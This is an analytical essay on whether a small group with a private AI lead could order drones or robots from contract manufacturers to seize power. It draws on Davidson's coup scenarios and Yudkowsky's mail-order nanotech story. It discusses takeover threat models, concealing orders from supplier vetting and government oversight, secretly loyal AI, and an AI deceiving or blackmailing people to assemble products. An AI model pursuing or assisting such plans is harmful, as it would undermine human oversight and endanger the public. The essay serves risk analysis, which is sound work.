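# Renting production from contract manufacturers instead of building factories: could a small group with a private AI lead do it?

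## What a buyer rents from a contract manufacturer

Contract manufacturers make goods to other firms' designs or orders. They provide the factory, machines and workers, and the customer sells the product under its own name. Most smartphones, laptops and servers are made this way, as are most advanced chips and many of the metal and plastic parts in satellites, aircraft and industrial machinery.

Suppose a few people, most likely the leaders of a frontier AI company, had sole access to AI systems well ahead of everyone else's. They would still need physical goods, such as robots, drones, computers and machines. A new factory takes years to build, and their AI lead, the time for which their systems stay clearly stronger than anyone else's, might not last that long. Ordering from contract manufacturers, which already have factories, looks like a way to avoid the delay. How well this would work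 depends first on what those firms sell and what they keep.

### Making or buying

A company that needs 5,000 aluminium brackets can buy a milling machine, find room for it and hire someone to run it, or it can send a drawing to a shop that has all of these. The machine costs nearly as much standing idle as it does cutting metal, so owning one makes sense only for a company with enough work to keep it busy. A shop with forty customers fills the gaps in one customer's demand with another's orders. Setup also costs money, because someone has to program the machine, build the fixtures that hold the work and perhaps design a mould before it makes the first good part. The technology writer Vernon points out in *Manufacturing and the US Economy* that the simplest way to reduce the setup cost per unit is to spread it over many units.

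Chips are the extreme case because the plants cost billions. NVIDIA, which designs chips, writes in the *Business* section of its early 2026 annual report that contracting lets it "avoid many of the significant costs and risks" of owning factories.

The supplier's margin is also thin. Foxconn, the Taiwanese firm best known for assembling iPhones, had a gross margin (what remains of revenue after the direct cost of the goods) of 6.02 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Taiwanese reporter 黃 (2026) in *鴻海Q3獲利創高、EPS達5.51元！營業利益率也改善 全年展望喊上修*. Apple's gross margin on its products was 36.8 percent in the year to September 2025, according to its annual report to investors, *Form 10-K* (2025). Part of that gap probably comes from bookkeeping, since the price of a server can include very expensive chips on which the assembler adds little markup. Even so, the buyer pays a modest premium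 to use somebody else's plant.

The buyer gives up control. Apple warns investors that outsourcing reduces its direct control over production and distribution, and that this has at times hurt the cost, quality or quantity of what it received. Economists have built a theory of ownership around this loss of control.

### The kinds of supplier

Electronics manufacturing services (EMS) firms solder components onto circuit boards, build the boards into finished products, then test and pack them. The largest is Foxconn, formally Hon Hai Precision Industry, and other well-known examples are Jabil and Flex. Foxconn's 2025 revenue was about $257 billion, according to WFMJ's *Foxconn reports record revenue driven by AI demand*. It employed 912,210 people in 2019, according to World Benchmarking Alliance's *Foxconn*. That figure is old but still gives the order of magnitude.

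Foxconn's typical job used to be making phones, and Apple still brought in around half of the firm's revenue in 2025, according to Morningstar's *Hon Hai Precision Industry Co Ltd*. Foxconn's business is shifting towards AI hardware. Cloud and networking products made up 54 percent of sales in the third quarter of 2026, against 29 percent for consumer devices, 黃 reported. Foxconn's Houston plant, for example, builds AI servers for Nvidia, according to The Standard's *Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant*.

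An original design manufacturer (ODM) designs the product as well as making it. Quanta Computer of Taiwan, with revenue well above $30 billion a year, develops laptops and servers that other companies sell under their own brands. A buyer with few engineers can start from a model that the ODM already knows how to build and ask for changes. But the supplier may own much or all of the design, and can then sell a similar one to a competitor. Many large Taiwanese firms do both EMS and ODM work.

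Foundries make chips that their customers have designed. The largest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose revenue passed $100 billion in 2025. A typical job is a run of wafers for Nvidia or Apple. Wafers are silicon discs that each carry hundreds of copies of a chip. Customers have to follow the foundry's own design rules for a given process, so moving a finished design to another foundry takes a lot of rework.

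Packaging and test firms turn wafers into usable components. They cut each wafer into chips, mount each chip on a base that carries its electrical connections, and check that it works. ASE of Taiwan leads this trade, and Amkor of Arizona, with sales of roughly $6.5 billion a year, is another large supplier. Packaging the most demanding chips has become a specialised step of its own. NVIDIA, for example, relies on CoWoS, a TSMC technique that sets processor and memory side by side on a shared layer.

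Machine shops are at the other end of the scale. They cut metal or plastic parts to a customer's drawing, often a few dozen at a time. Chris Power said in a podcast interview that about 4,000 small shops share the American market for high-precision parts in space, defence and chipmaking equipment, which he put at about $50 billion a year (Power and Hsu 2022, *LA Tech Week 2022*). That averages about $12.5 million per shop. Power founded Hadrian, which sells an automated alternative to these shops, so he has an interest in portraying the trade as fragmented and run by owners near retirement. Hadrian's typical job is a batch of parts for a rocket or satellite maker.

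On-demand platforms sell this kind of work through a website, where the customer uploads a design and software prices it. SendCutSend, which began selling custom sheet-metal parts in 2018, runs its own machines. By Vernon's account, it has passed $100 million in annual sales with about 350 employees. Its early customers included car enthusiasts who wanted a bracket or a panel. Xometry sends most of its jobs to a network of independent shops, so the buyer may never deal with the shop that made the part.

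### From design file to shipment

Suppose a robotics company wants 20,000 control units, each a circuit board in a plastic case with a metal plate to carry off heat. It sends several EMS firms a package of files: the board layout, 3D models of the case and the plate, drawings with the tolerance for each dimension, a list of every component down to the screws, and a test specification. If something is missing from the package, a firm will ask about it or, worse, guess.

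The supplier's engineers then prepare a quotation. They ask distributors for component prices, estimate labour and machine time, and look for features that will cause problems on the production line. They may ask for a thicker wall in the case, or a substitute for a connector that is hard to get. The quotation usually has a one-off charge for tooling and engineering and a price per unit that falls with volume. The two sides also agree whether the supplier buys the components (a "turnkey" job) or the customer buys them and sends them in (a "consigned" job). The customer accepts by issuing a purchase order, a binding commitment to a quantity, a price and a delivery date.

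The next item is tooling, meaning the moulds, dies, fixtures and test equipment that serve only one product. The control unit needs a steel mould for its case, a stencil for applying solder and a fixture that holds each board during testing. Vernon writes that a mould can take months, although a machine can often cut the steel within hours. Most of the skilled labour goes into designing the mould and trying it out. Tool-making is a separate trade, and Foxconn started in it in 1974, according to Hon Hai's *Company introduction*. The customer normally pays for the tooling and owns it, but leaves it in the supplier's building.

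The first samples show whether all this works. The supplier measures them against the drawings, and for a new electronic product it commonly builds several small batches with different aims. An early batch tests whether the design functions. A later one, made with the real tooling, goes through heat, drop and endurance tests. The production line's ordinary workers build the last batch at near full speed, because a product that engineers can build by hand may still be too hard to make on a line. After any failure, someone has to rework the mould or the board layout.

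Volume production starts slowly once the customer approves the samples. The yield, the share of units that pass inspection, tends to start low and rise as workers and engineers find the causes of defects. Apple tells investors to expect limited supply of components that use new technologies "until the suppliers' yields have matured", or until suppliers have added capacity. After a final test, finished units are boxed and handed to a freight company. The contract sets the point at which ownership and risk pass to the customer. The tooling stays with the supplier, and a repeat order can skip most of the earlier steps.

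The process is much shorter for a sheet-metal bracket from SendCutSend. As Vernon describes it, the website immediately shows whether the firm can make the part, at what price and by when. The customer pays by card, software writes the machine instructions and finds a slot in the queue, and workers may spend only a few minutes on the part. Delivery takes a few days. This works because the bracket, unlike the control unit, needs little discussion and no custom tooling. It is a single part in a standard material, made by laser cutting and bending.

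### Goods, reserved capacity and dedicated equipment

Such a purchase order buys finished goods. The customer gets the units and usually the tooling. The supplier keeps the building and the general-purpose machines, employs the workers, and holds the plant's operating permits. It also keeps most of the production knowledge, which is what one must know beyond the design to make a product reliably and in volume. Once the order is complete, the customer has no claim on the plant's later output.

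Even very large buyers rely largely on short commitments like these. Apple's quarterly report, *Q3 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026), lists $57.0 billion of manufacturing purchase obligations at the end of June 2026, which cover components and subassemblies as well as final assembly. Of this, $56.2 billion was due within twelve months.

A buyer who wants more certainty can reserve a share of capacity before it needs the goods. In periods of growth, NVIDIA may place orders it cannot cancel, earlier than its usual lead times (the time from order to delivery) would require. It may also pay premiums or put down deposits. Reservations matter most in a shortage, like the present one in chips and memory, when suppliers divide scarce output among their customers (the industry calls this allocation). But the supplier still keeps everything it would keep under a plain purchase order. The customer has only a promise,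 and if the supplier breaks it, the customer can sue for damages, which may not make up for the missing chips.

Third, the customer can own the production equipment and have the supplier run it. Apple has binding commitments to buy capital assets for making its products, and since its partners do nearly all the assembly, much of that equipment is presumably in their plants. Apple does not disclose how much. Its accounts give a single figure, $83.4 billion at original cost, for all its machinery, equipment and internal software. Owning the equipment gives a customer a say over what the machines make and for whom. But the supplier still provides the floor space, power supply, permits and workers, so a customer that took its machines back would not get the people who know how to set them up.

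Some contracts come close to this without transferring ownership. Under American accounting rules, a supply contract can contain a lease if the customer controls the use of a particular asset, even one that the supplier owns and operates. Apple rents production almost literally through such contracts. It reported $16.1 billion of variable lease costs for its 2025 financial year, compared with $2.1 billion of fixed costs on its operating leases, and the variable payments depend mainly on how much output it buys from the leased assets.

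### How far Apple and Nvidia take the model

Apple sold $307 billion worth of products in its 2025 financial year, and outside partners, mostly in Asia, did the final assembly of substantially all its hardware. Apple buys many components itself and sells them to the firms that assemble its products, which presumably gives it some control over the price of scarce parts and where they go. In September 2025, manufacturing partners owed Apple $33.2 billion, and two of them accounted for 69 percent of that. Because Apple relies so heavily on a few firms, each is hard to replace.

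Nvidia has gone further and uses suppliers at every stage of manufacture. TSMC and Samsung make its wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory, and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet are among the firms that assemble, test and package the final products. Nvidia's breakdown of its roughly 42,000 employees in early 2026 has no category for factory workers. It lists 31,000 in research and development and the rest in sales, marketing, operations and administration.

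A company can reach the top of the hardware industry while other firms do nearly all its manufacturing, but that doesn't mean a handful of people could do the same. Apple employs about 166,000 people. Many work in shops and services, but it also needs staff to write specifications, approve samples and track down defects in other firms' plants. Strong AI systems might take over much of the paperwork and some of the engineering. Relationships with suppliers are harder to create. Even Apple, after decades of outsourcing, warns that changing or adding to its supply chain takes "considerable time and resources", and a group placing its first orders would have to build a whole supply chain.

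## The argument that ordering can replace building

Some researchers worry about a customer who would order goods as Apple and Nvidia do, but use them to take power instead of selling them. The fullest account comes from Tom Davidson, who studies AI-assisted seizures of power at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, he described three ways a very small group with highly capable AI might take over a country. He mostly has the United States in mind.

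### Three routes to power

The plotters of a military coup seize power using armed forces that the state has already paid for. More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide in the second half of the twentieth century, but very few were in mature democracies, where soldiers are strongly committed to the constitution. Davidson worries that armies will replace soldiers with AI-controlled robots. These robots might obey whoever commands them, or the AI's developers might have secretly made it loyal to themselves.

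Autocratisation is slower. An elected leader removes the checks on their own power one by one, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela. AI could help with campaigning, persuasion and legal manoeuvres. But Davidson finds it hard to see how this would quickly give anyone complete control of the United States, because changing the constitution takes large majorities and several years.

Davidson calls the third route self-built hard power, meaning "creating your own armed forces and broad economic might" to overthrow the government. He notes that the routes can be combined, but only this one requires the group to obtain large numbers of machines for itself, so it is the route where contract manufacturers might matter. It also has the least precedent. Davidson knows of no private group that developed a new technology and then used it to seize a country.

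The group might not need many machines. When his interviewer asked for the minimum, Davidson suggested "maybe as few as just 10,000 drones". In his scenario, the group would seize a few symbolic targets, arrest or intimidate the key people and keep other forces from intervening, rather than defeat the whole army. Meanwhile, its AI systems would build alliances and make it look stronger than it was.

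In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on a podcast about AI safety research, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to argue that soldiers want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side. A coup therefore succeeds once everyone expects it to. Plotters with a tenth of the army can win even if most soldiers privately prefer the old government, as long as those soldiers don't know how many others agree with them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists successful coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon and 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in the 1960s, and by 10 in Ghana in 1981.

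These cases are good evidence that a coup doesn't need a large force, but weaker evidence that 10,000 privately owned drones would be enough. The soldiers in Gabon and Ghana belonged to the national army, so other units could believe that the army supported the coup. Drones sent by a company would look more like an attack from outside, which would give the army an obvious reason to fight back. Davidson gives no calculation for his figure, so it is probably best read as a guess at the order of magnitude.

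The guess still matters a good deal for ordering. Ten thousand units is half the size of the control-unit job described earlier, and a small order by the standards of consumer electronics. Davidson's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, spoke of millions or tens of millions of drones. An order of that size would be much harder to place and to hide.

### Where the machines would come from

In Davidson's scenario, the group makes its drones in its own factories. In one version, an AI company moves into industrial robots and opens a few plants, which secretly make tiny military drones. The plants are fully automated, so they have no workers who might notice, refuse or tell somebody.

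In the other version, the company operates openly at first. It spends longer building a legitimate industrial base in materials, energy, electronics and robotics, and most people welcome the growth. By the end it could switch production to weapons within a few months, and the threat of doing so might be enough. The base could belong to one visible company, a network of subsidiaries, or even independent firms that all depend on the same AI.

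Davidson and colleagues think a military build-up is more likely to happen openly. They write that a chief executive who went directly for a secret one would be choosing a "riskier and less plausible" path. They also mention a head of state or senior officer who abuses military procurement to assemble a personal guard. This case is the closest to ordering, since procurement normally means buying from existing suppliers.

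They argue that a private army today takes many people a long time to build, so somebody notices and the state shuts it down. But they think a company far ahead in AI could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and automated production would remove the need for so many people.

But someone first has to build the automated factories, and it is unclear how soon anyone could run them. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate whether AI will soon be able to run factories, mines and chip plants with no human help. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes how robot factories could build more and better robot factories, but someone would still have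 to build the first robots.

A group might therefore have its AI lead well before it had any factories, and ordering is the obvious way to fill that gap.

But Davidson's case for secrecy depends on factories with nobody in them. A contract manufacturer's factory is full of people, many of whom have to study the design or handle the product. A group that orders goods instead of building factories therefore saves time but gives up much of the secrecy Davidson describes.

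### The mail-order laboratory

The idea that an AI could order what it needs dates back to at least 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about advanced AI, described it in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. He was answering the objection, still raised today, that however fast an AI thinks, it can act only as fast as the people and machines that carry out its instructions.

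Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only through extremely slow mechanical arms. It would put all its ingenuity into finding the shortest path to a faster arm. His candidate was molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things by placing individual molecules or atoms.

In Yudkowsky's example, the AI works out how to design proteins that do particular jobs. It emails the designs to commercial laboratories, which send back the products by courier. It then uses payment, blackmail or deception to get someone to combine them. The result is a crude molecular machine that can build better ones. Some laboratories already advertised a 72-hour turnaround, and Yudkowsky imagined the whole sequence taking about a week. He repeated a short version in *AGI Ruin* (2022) and presented it as a lower bound on what a sufficiently powerful AI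 could do.

The AI in this story owns no factory or laboratory. It buys services that other customers can also buy, and its only advantage is knowing what to order. A human group would be better placed in one respect, because it could sign contracts and rent premises in its own name without having to trick a stranger into helping.

Critics have objected that a laboratory that makes custom proteins ships tiny amounts, whereas anyone who wants to compete with governments and armies needs equipment in bulk. To produce more by itself, the AI would need laboratory space, machines, permits and probably lawyers. The critics say a clever enough AI might get all of these, but not within days.

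Defenders answer that the amount hardly matters if the product copies itself, since thirty doublings turn a milligram into about a tonne. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, describes hypothetical molecular factories that double in number every hour. At that rate, thirty doublings would take 30 hours. Even if this is right, it doesn't help a customer who wants 10,000 drones, because drones don't copy themselves and somebody has to make each one.

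The online essay *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* raises a deeper objection, that a new kind of machine needs many rounds of testing in first-rate laboratories. Nobody yet knows enough about how the parts would behave. The basic laws of physics are known, but simulating a large system from them is impossible in practice, so engineers rely on models they have checked against measurements. The AI also could not disguise the experiments as unrelated work, since most of what it needed to learn would be specific to these machines.

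Yudkowsky replied that people had used this kind of reasoning in 2008 to tell him that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which was far from a superintelligence, later did so for a great many proteins. Another commenter objected that AlphaFold still makes errors, and that small errors add up in a design that has to work the first time. AlphaFold also learned from a large database of structures measured in laboratories. Its success shows that AI can get much more out of existing data than sceptics expected, but it is weaker evidence that AI can manage when the data don't exist.

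Other defenders rely on robust design. They argue that a designer who made very few mistakes could add safety margins and backups, much as engineers made bridges stronger than necessary long before they could calculate the stresses. The best guess in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It is that the problem is mostly "a cognitive challenge" and that the testing would be fairly short. The supplement also says that the book's case doesn't depend on nanotechnology, which the book's takeover scenario leaves out.

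In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds it quite plausible that automating AI research would quickly produce AI far better than human experts. It is much less sure that enough of these AI workers could then create radical physical technologies within a couple of years. Forethought likewise allows that some technologies may have to wait for the physical infrastructure needed to run experiments.

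Most of this dispute is about technology that doesn't exist yet. Circuit boards are an exception, as the essay on nanobots concedes. An experienced engineer can design a complex board with a good chance that it works the first time, because the maker of each chip has already established how it behaves. The same is largely true of motors, batteries and sheet metal. A group that ordered drones or robots built from such parts could skip much of the research, but would still have to find out whether a factory could make thousands of them reliably.

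However, the more ordinary the product, the less the group's AI lead helps, because anyone with money can order ordinary drones. Davidson's route depends partly on the AI systems inventing weapons that existing forces cannot match, and more novel weapons will need more experiments. Ordering probably works best for a familiar machine whose advantage lies in its control software, because the group can install that after delivery.

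### Six conditions

The claim that ordering can replace building only makes sense for particular goods in a particular quantity, such as 10,000 drones or 50,000 servers. Assume that the group can pay for them. The argument then has six premises:

1. Makeability: suppliers can make the goods to the group's design or order, using equipment and production knowledge that they already have or that the group can give them.
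2. Capacity: those suppliers have enough free capacity for the quantity the group needs, or will free it by making other customers wait.
3. Time: working goods arrive in that quantity early enough for the group to use them while its AI lead lasts.
4. Acceptance: the suppliers agree to the order after customer vetting (their checks on who a customer is, where the goods will go and what they are for), and no law or licensing authority stops them.
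5. Secrecy: nobody who could stop the group learns enough from its orders to do so in time.
6. Control: no supplier or government can cut the group off from the goods, or from any further production it relies on, for as long as it needs them.

If all six hold, the group can get the goods without building a factory. It could still fail to take power with them, because 10,000 drones, or whatever the figure is, might not be enough.

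The same set of orders has to meet all six conditions, so it isn't enough to find one supplier that is quick, another that is discreet and another that can make the product. In the same chapter as his own scenario, Yudkowsky warns that each added detail makes a story less probable, yet people often find the more detailed story more convincing. If each condition had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all six holding would be about 26 percent.

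That sum is only an illustration. The conditions are not independent, because a rich and respected customer can meet several of them more easily. The group can also try another factory or a different product if one factory turns it down. Yudkowsky similarly answers people who find a flaw in one particular path by saying that an intelligent planner takes another. The argument would fail if one condition failed for nearly every useful product and supplier.

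Many goals need fewer than six. A company that wants to sell household robots needs suppliers that can make them, have spare capacity and accept the order. It has nothing to hide beyond ordinary trade secrets. Its deadline comes from competitors, and it can accept the risk that suppliers might one day drop it, as Apple does. An AI company that orders more servers is in much the same position, except that it may lose part of its AI lead if they arrive late.

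A group might also order robots and machine tools to equip its own factory. Once they arrive, the group depends on the supplier only for spare parts and service, so control matters less. But ordering the machines shortens the work of building a factory rather than replacing it.

Taking power by force with ordered goods requires all six, and how hard the last one, control, is depends on the plan. For a single stock of drones, control may only require getting them delivered and keeping them working. Control is much harder in Davidson's open version if rented plants replace the company's own, because those plants would have to keep producing after the company had turned against the government, in buildings someone else owns and with workers who might leave.

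### Open and concealed ordering

In open ordering, a known company buys under its own name and truthfully states a lawful purpose, such as equipping warehouses with robots or a data centre with servers. In concealed ordering, the group hides its purpose, its identity or both.

When a customer buys openly under its own name, suppliers can check its accounts and hope for repeat business, so they have a reason to accept the job and make room for it. The customer can also pay deposits to reserve capacity, as Nvidia does. Perhaps the biggest advantage is an early start. Nobody finds it strange that an AI company buys robots, so the company can place its orders years before its AI lead becomes decisive. Davidson imagines that lead lasting perhaps a year. A delivery time that would ruin a plan confined to that year may hardly matter if the company orders early.

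The open customer can't order whatever it likes. A warehouse robot isn't a weapon, and turning thousands of them into weapons is a manufacturing job in itself. Davidson imagines such a company insisting that its products are "just general purpose robots", and benefiting from real uncertainty about how easily it could convert them. Wiblin adds that the company would probably also be a military contractor, so it could legitimately own weapons plants. But the government would then be its customer and would have good reason to watch what it made.

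The company does not need to hide any single order, but officials, competitors and journalists can all see the total growing. Davidson regards government oversight during such a build-up as a safeguard, but warns that the company might find plenty of reasons to resist it. If the government decided to act, it would know which suppliers to contact.

A group that conceals only its purpose keeps its reputation and credit, but it has to pass the goods off as something else to engineers whose job is to examine the design. A group that hides its identity becomes a new customer with no history. Suppliers have more reason to question such a customer and little reason to put it ahead of firms they have served for years, especially during a shortage. The group also cannot easily sue a supplier that fails to deliver, because a court case would reveal the facts it wants to hide.

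Davidson and colleagues point out that a chief executive could use subsidiaries and companies owned by allies to obscure how much economic power they had. This may hide who owns a business, but it does less to hide what a factory is making. If the group divided the work among many suppliers, each would see less of the whole, but someone would then have to assemble the pieces. For that the group would need premises, test equipment and either workers or robots, so it would be running the kind of factory it had meant to avoid by ordering.

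A large programme therefore suits an open customer, because suppliers compete for big accounts, while a concealed customer has to stay small. Concealed ordering is at least worth examining if Davidson's 10,000 drones would be enough, but a group that needed millions would have to order openly.

An order can also move from one category to the other after delivery. A company may buy robots openly for a purpose its leaders sincerely intend, and those leaders may later find an opportunity they hadn't planned for. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible power-seekers start out wanting much less than control of a country. Customer vetting can catch false statements, but it would miss this case because the leaders were telling the truth about their intentions when they placed the order.

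## Which products can be made from a customer's design

Makeability, the first of the six conditions, has to hold for every part of a product. A robot can contain several hundred kinds of part, and it won't work if even one is unavailable. Some parts can be bought from an almost unlimited number of suppliers, while others come from two or three firms in the world.

### Three classes of goods

Catalogue parts are the easiest to get. Their makers design them for many customers, publish data sheets and sell them through distributors. Screws, bearings, battery cells, cameras, small motors and most chips are sold this way, as are many complete machines, such as robot arms, milling machines and servers. If a standard product will do, the group doesn't need to have one made to its own design.

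A second class is custom parts that thousands of shops can make, such as brackets, shafts, plastic cases and ordinary circuit boards. They need common machines and materials, and the drawing contains nearly all the information a competent shop needs. Some factories specialise in switching between designs. *This American factory claims to beat Chinese PCB suppliers on speed* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes CircuitHub's automated plant, which makes 100 custom board designs at once. *Toward deep automation* argues that computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools and 3D printers can make one-off parts with very little labour, if the design suits the process and someone has programmed the machines in detail.

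Only a few plants can make products in the third class. TSMC produces most of the world's leading-edge chips, and only Samsung and Intel come close. Precision gear reducers turn the fast, weak rotation of a motor into a slow, strong one with almost no play, and most joints of an industrial robot arm need one. Two Japanese firms, Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco, have long led this trade, although Chinese makers are catching up. The hard part is getting the steel, heat treatment and grinding right so that the teeth stay accurate over years of use, since the shape of the gears is fairly well known. Some advanced circuit-board materials have even fewer suppliers. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, makes nearly all of the insulating film used in the bases that high-end processors sit on.

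A part that few plants can make may still be easy to specify. Harmonic Drive Systems sells gear reducers from a catalogue, and chip foundries make other firms' designs. A group that accepts a standard reducer knows it can be made, but has few alternatives if the maker is at capacity or declines the order. A new part of this kind, such as a reducer at half the usual weight, might be impossible to make. Only a handful of firms could attempt it, and they would have to change a process that took them decades to refine.

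The group could also design around the scarce part. Many gear shops can cut simple planetary gears, which will do for some robot joints if the designer accepts more weight or play. *Toward deep automation* predicts that AI will be most useful in this kind of work, fitting machines to the available manufacturing processes. This approach has limits, since no machine shop can substitute for a chip foundry. But a small drone needs little from the third class beyond chips that distributors already stock, while a humanoid robot with dozens of precise joints depends on that class much more.

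### From a correct design to a working product

No machine cuts metal to an exact dimension, so a drawing also states tolerances, the errors the designer will accept. When parts are assembled, their errors can add up. Suppose ten parts sit in a row, each with a tolerance of 0.1 mm either way, and the mechanism works only if the row is within 0.2 mm of its intended length. At worst, the row could be off by 1 mm. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, with 0.1 mm equal to three standard deviations, the standard deviation of the row is √10 × 0.033 mm, or about 0.105 mm. Roughly 6 percent of the assemblies then fail, even though almost every part in them is within tolerance. The designer can tighten the tolerances, which raises the price and rules out some shops, or add a way of adjusting the mechanism.

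Some designs are correct on paper but impossible to make. A milling cutter's holder is much wider than the cutter, so the cutter may not reach the bottom of a deep, narrow pocket. A plastic case needs slightly tapered walls or it will stick in the mould. Engineers call removing such problems design for manufacture, and O'Reilly's *The hardware startup* lists related work on assembly, testing and cost. Design for assembly includes making sure that a screwdriver can reach every screw.

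The small batches described earlier for the control unit come next. Electronics firms call the main ones the engineering, design and production validation tests (EVT, DVT and PVT). The figures below come from *EVT, DVT, PVT Stage Gate Definitions*, a guide by the chief executive of Instrumental, which sells inspection software. She has an interest in stressing defects, but she draws on more than a hundred product launches.

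| Build | Typical quantity | Purpose | Common trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 10 or fewer | Try out the main ideas | Parts don't fit together |
| EVT | 100 to 1,000 | Settle the design, using the intended materials and processes | Up to about 40 percent of units fail |
| DVT | 300 to 2,000 | Check the yield with production tooling | A process such as gluing is still unreliable |
| PVT | 1,000 to 20,000 | Check the yield at full production speed | One supplier's low yield holds up the line |

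Smaller firms build fewer units. Bolt's *The Illustrated Guide to Product Development* gives 50 to 200 for the design validation test.

Tooling is one reason for having several builds. The first may use soft tools, which are cheap but wear out quickly, while the second should use the hard steel tools meant for production. Parts from soft and hard tools can differ slightly. Parts from two copies of the same steel mould can also differ slightly, so engineers qualify each extra tool before using its parts on the line.

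The product also needs its own test stations and limits for what counts as a pass. If the limits are too loose, faulty units reach the customer, and if they are too tight, the factory throws away good ones. A supplier can recognize a bad solder joint, but the group has to set the limits that depend on its own design, such as how much play its robot's wrist can tolerate.

Yields are low at first partly because small failure rates at each step compound. If a product goes through 50 steps and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, only about 60 percent of units come out right (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Raising each step to 99.9 percent brings the total to about 95 percent. Most of the work between the first build and the last is finding these small failures one at a time.

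A group that wanted 10,000 drones could avoid some of this work. A single production validation build can be that large, so the group might never need mass production. It could ignore scratches, which take consumer brands weeks to eliminate. Instrumental writes that the share of units with an acceptable finish often starts at zero. The group could also pay for 15,000 units and keep the 10,000 that passed, as long as the tests were good enough to identify defective units.

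Haste is a greater danger, because managers under pressure sometimes merge the engineering and design builds, hoping that an unfinished design will pass the later test. In Instrumental's experience, building an immature design in large numbers doesn't get the product out sooner. According to the guide, quality also tends to drop once the customer's engineers leave the factory. A small group can't watch many production lines in person, so it would need to hire engineers or find suppliers willing to share camera feeds and test data with its AI systems.

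### Copying the TEA laser

It is harder to say whether the group could write down everything a supplier needs to know. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a study of laser builders in the early 1970s, suggests that documents can leave out a great deal. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Harry Collins, a sociologist, traced how seven British laboratories set about building their own. He interviewed their staff and then visited the North American laboratories they had learned from.

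The laser's equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited a laboratory with a working laser, telephoned its staff or taken on someone who had worked there. Even then the first attempt often failed, and they had to call or visit again. One group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but it didn't work, they couldn't explain why, and they gave up.

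The experts often didn't know which details mattered. One laser worked only because of its transformer's inductance, an electrical property that people then considered insignificant. In another case, a laboratory passed on the equations for the curved electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which one recipient found impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well.

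Collins concluded that all knowledge rests partly on tacit rules, which people follow without being able to state them. His evidence is less clear-cut, because some of the missing information was withheld rather than tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article gives "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for others to do it. The sample was also small and the technology immature, and one developer had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked. But Collins (2001) cites later work that also found tacit knowledge involved in nuclear weapons development, biological procedures and veterinary surgery.

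After a British laboratory failed to build its own laser, it bought one from a company. A buyer doesn't need production knowledge that the supplier already has, and the supplier of a familiar product has most of it, so tacit knowledge is a reason to order such a product rather than build it. With a new kind of machine, nobody has the knowledge yet, so the group and its suppliers would have to discover it together during the validation builds.

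Much of what was tacit in 1970 might not be today. Sensors can record conditions that no worker would think to mention, simulation can show whether an electrode needs a tight tolerance, and an AI can phone an engineer to ask questions. According to The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived*, digital twins (detailed simulations of a product or a factory) are making it quicker and cheaper to test designs and processes. Siemens and some German machine-makers have agreed to pool data from their machines to train AI models. Collins compared acquiring tacit knowledge to learning a language, and AI systems have since learned languages from examples without anyone writing down the rules.

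This objection is strong where the knowledge was tacit only because nobody had measured the right thing. It is weaker on data, because language models learned from an enormous amount of text, and no comparable record exists of how a particular glue behaves on a particular production line. Suppliers and machine-makers own most of the records that do exist, and many small firms keep few. Brett Conner of the Society of Manufacturing Engineers told CUNY's journalism school that small and medium-sized manufacturers "are always lagging" in new technology. The general manager of one such firm, an anchor-maker with four machinists, saw no place for robots on his shop floor. A group with very capable AI might therefore learn production knowledge quickly, but it would first need access to a factory.

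### What AI can do now

AI has come furthest in designing electronics. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) describes how Claude designed a virtual pet, a hub for a voice assistant and a speakerphone. The prototypes worked without anyone having to correct the circuits. A little over a year earlier, the models Anthropic tried could not reliably lay out a circuit board. Three small gadgets are a narrow test, but they are about as complex as many useful control boards.

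OpenAI likewise promotes GPT-6 Astra as able to turn a circuit diagram into a complete board layout. Posch (2026), in *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?*, raised the possibility that this worked only under controlled conditions, like most automatic routing software, which draws the copper tracks that connect the components. *PCBWorld* (2026), a test environment released in July, found that large boards were still an open challenge for AI agents, but that result predates GPT-6 Astra and may be out of date. The later *PCBRouteAgent* (2026) counts a board as passing only if every connection is complete and the design software finds no rule errors. A board that passes may still overheat or interfere with its own radio, so someone has to build one and test it.

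AI is also shortening chip design. Roach (2026) reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that OpenAI used AI-assisted design to develop its Jalapeño chip in half the typical time. Faster design helps a company reach the foundry sooner, but the company still needs the foundry to make the chip.

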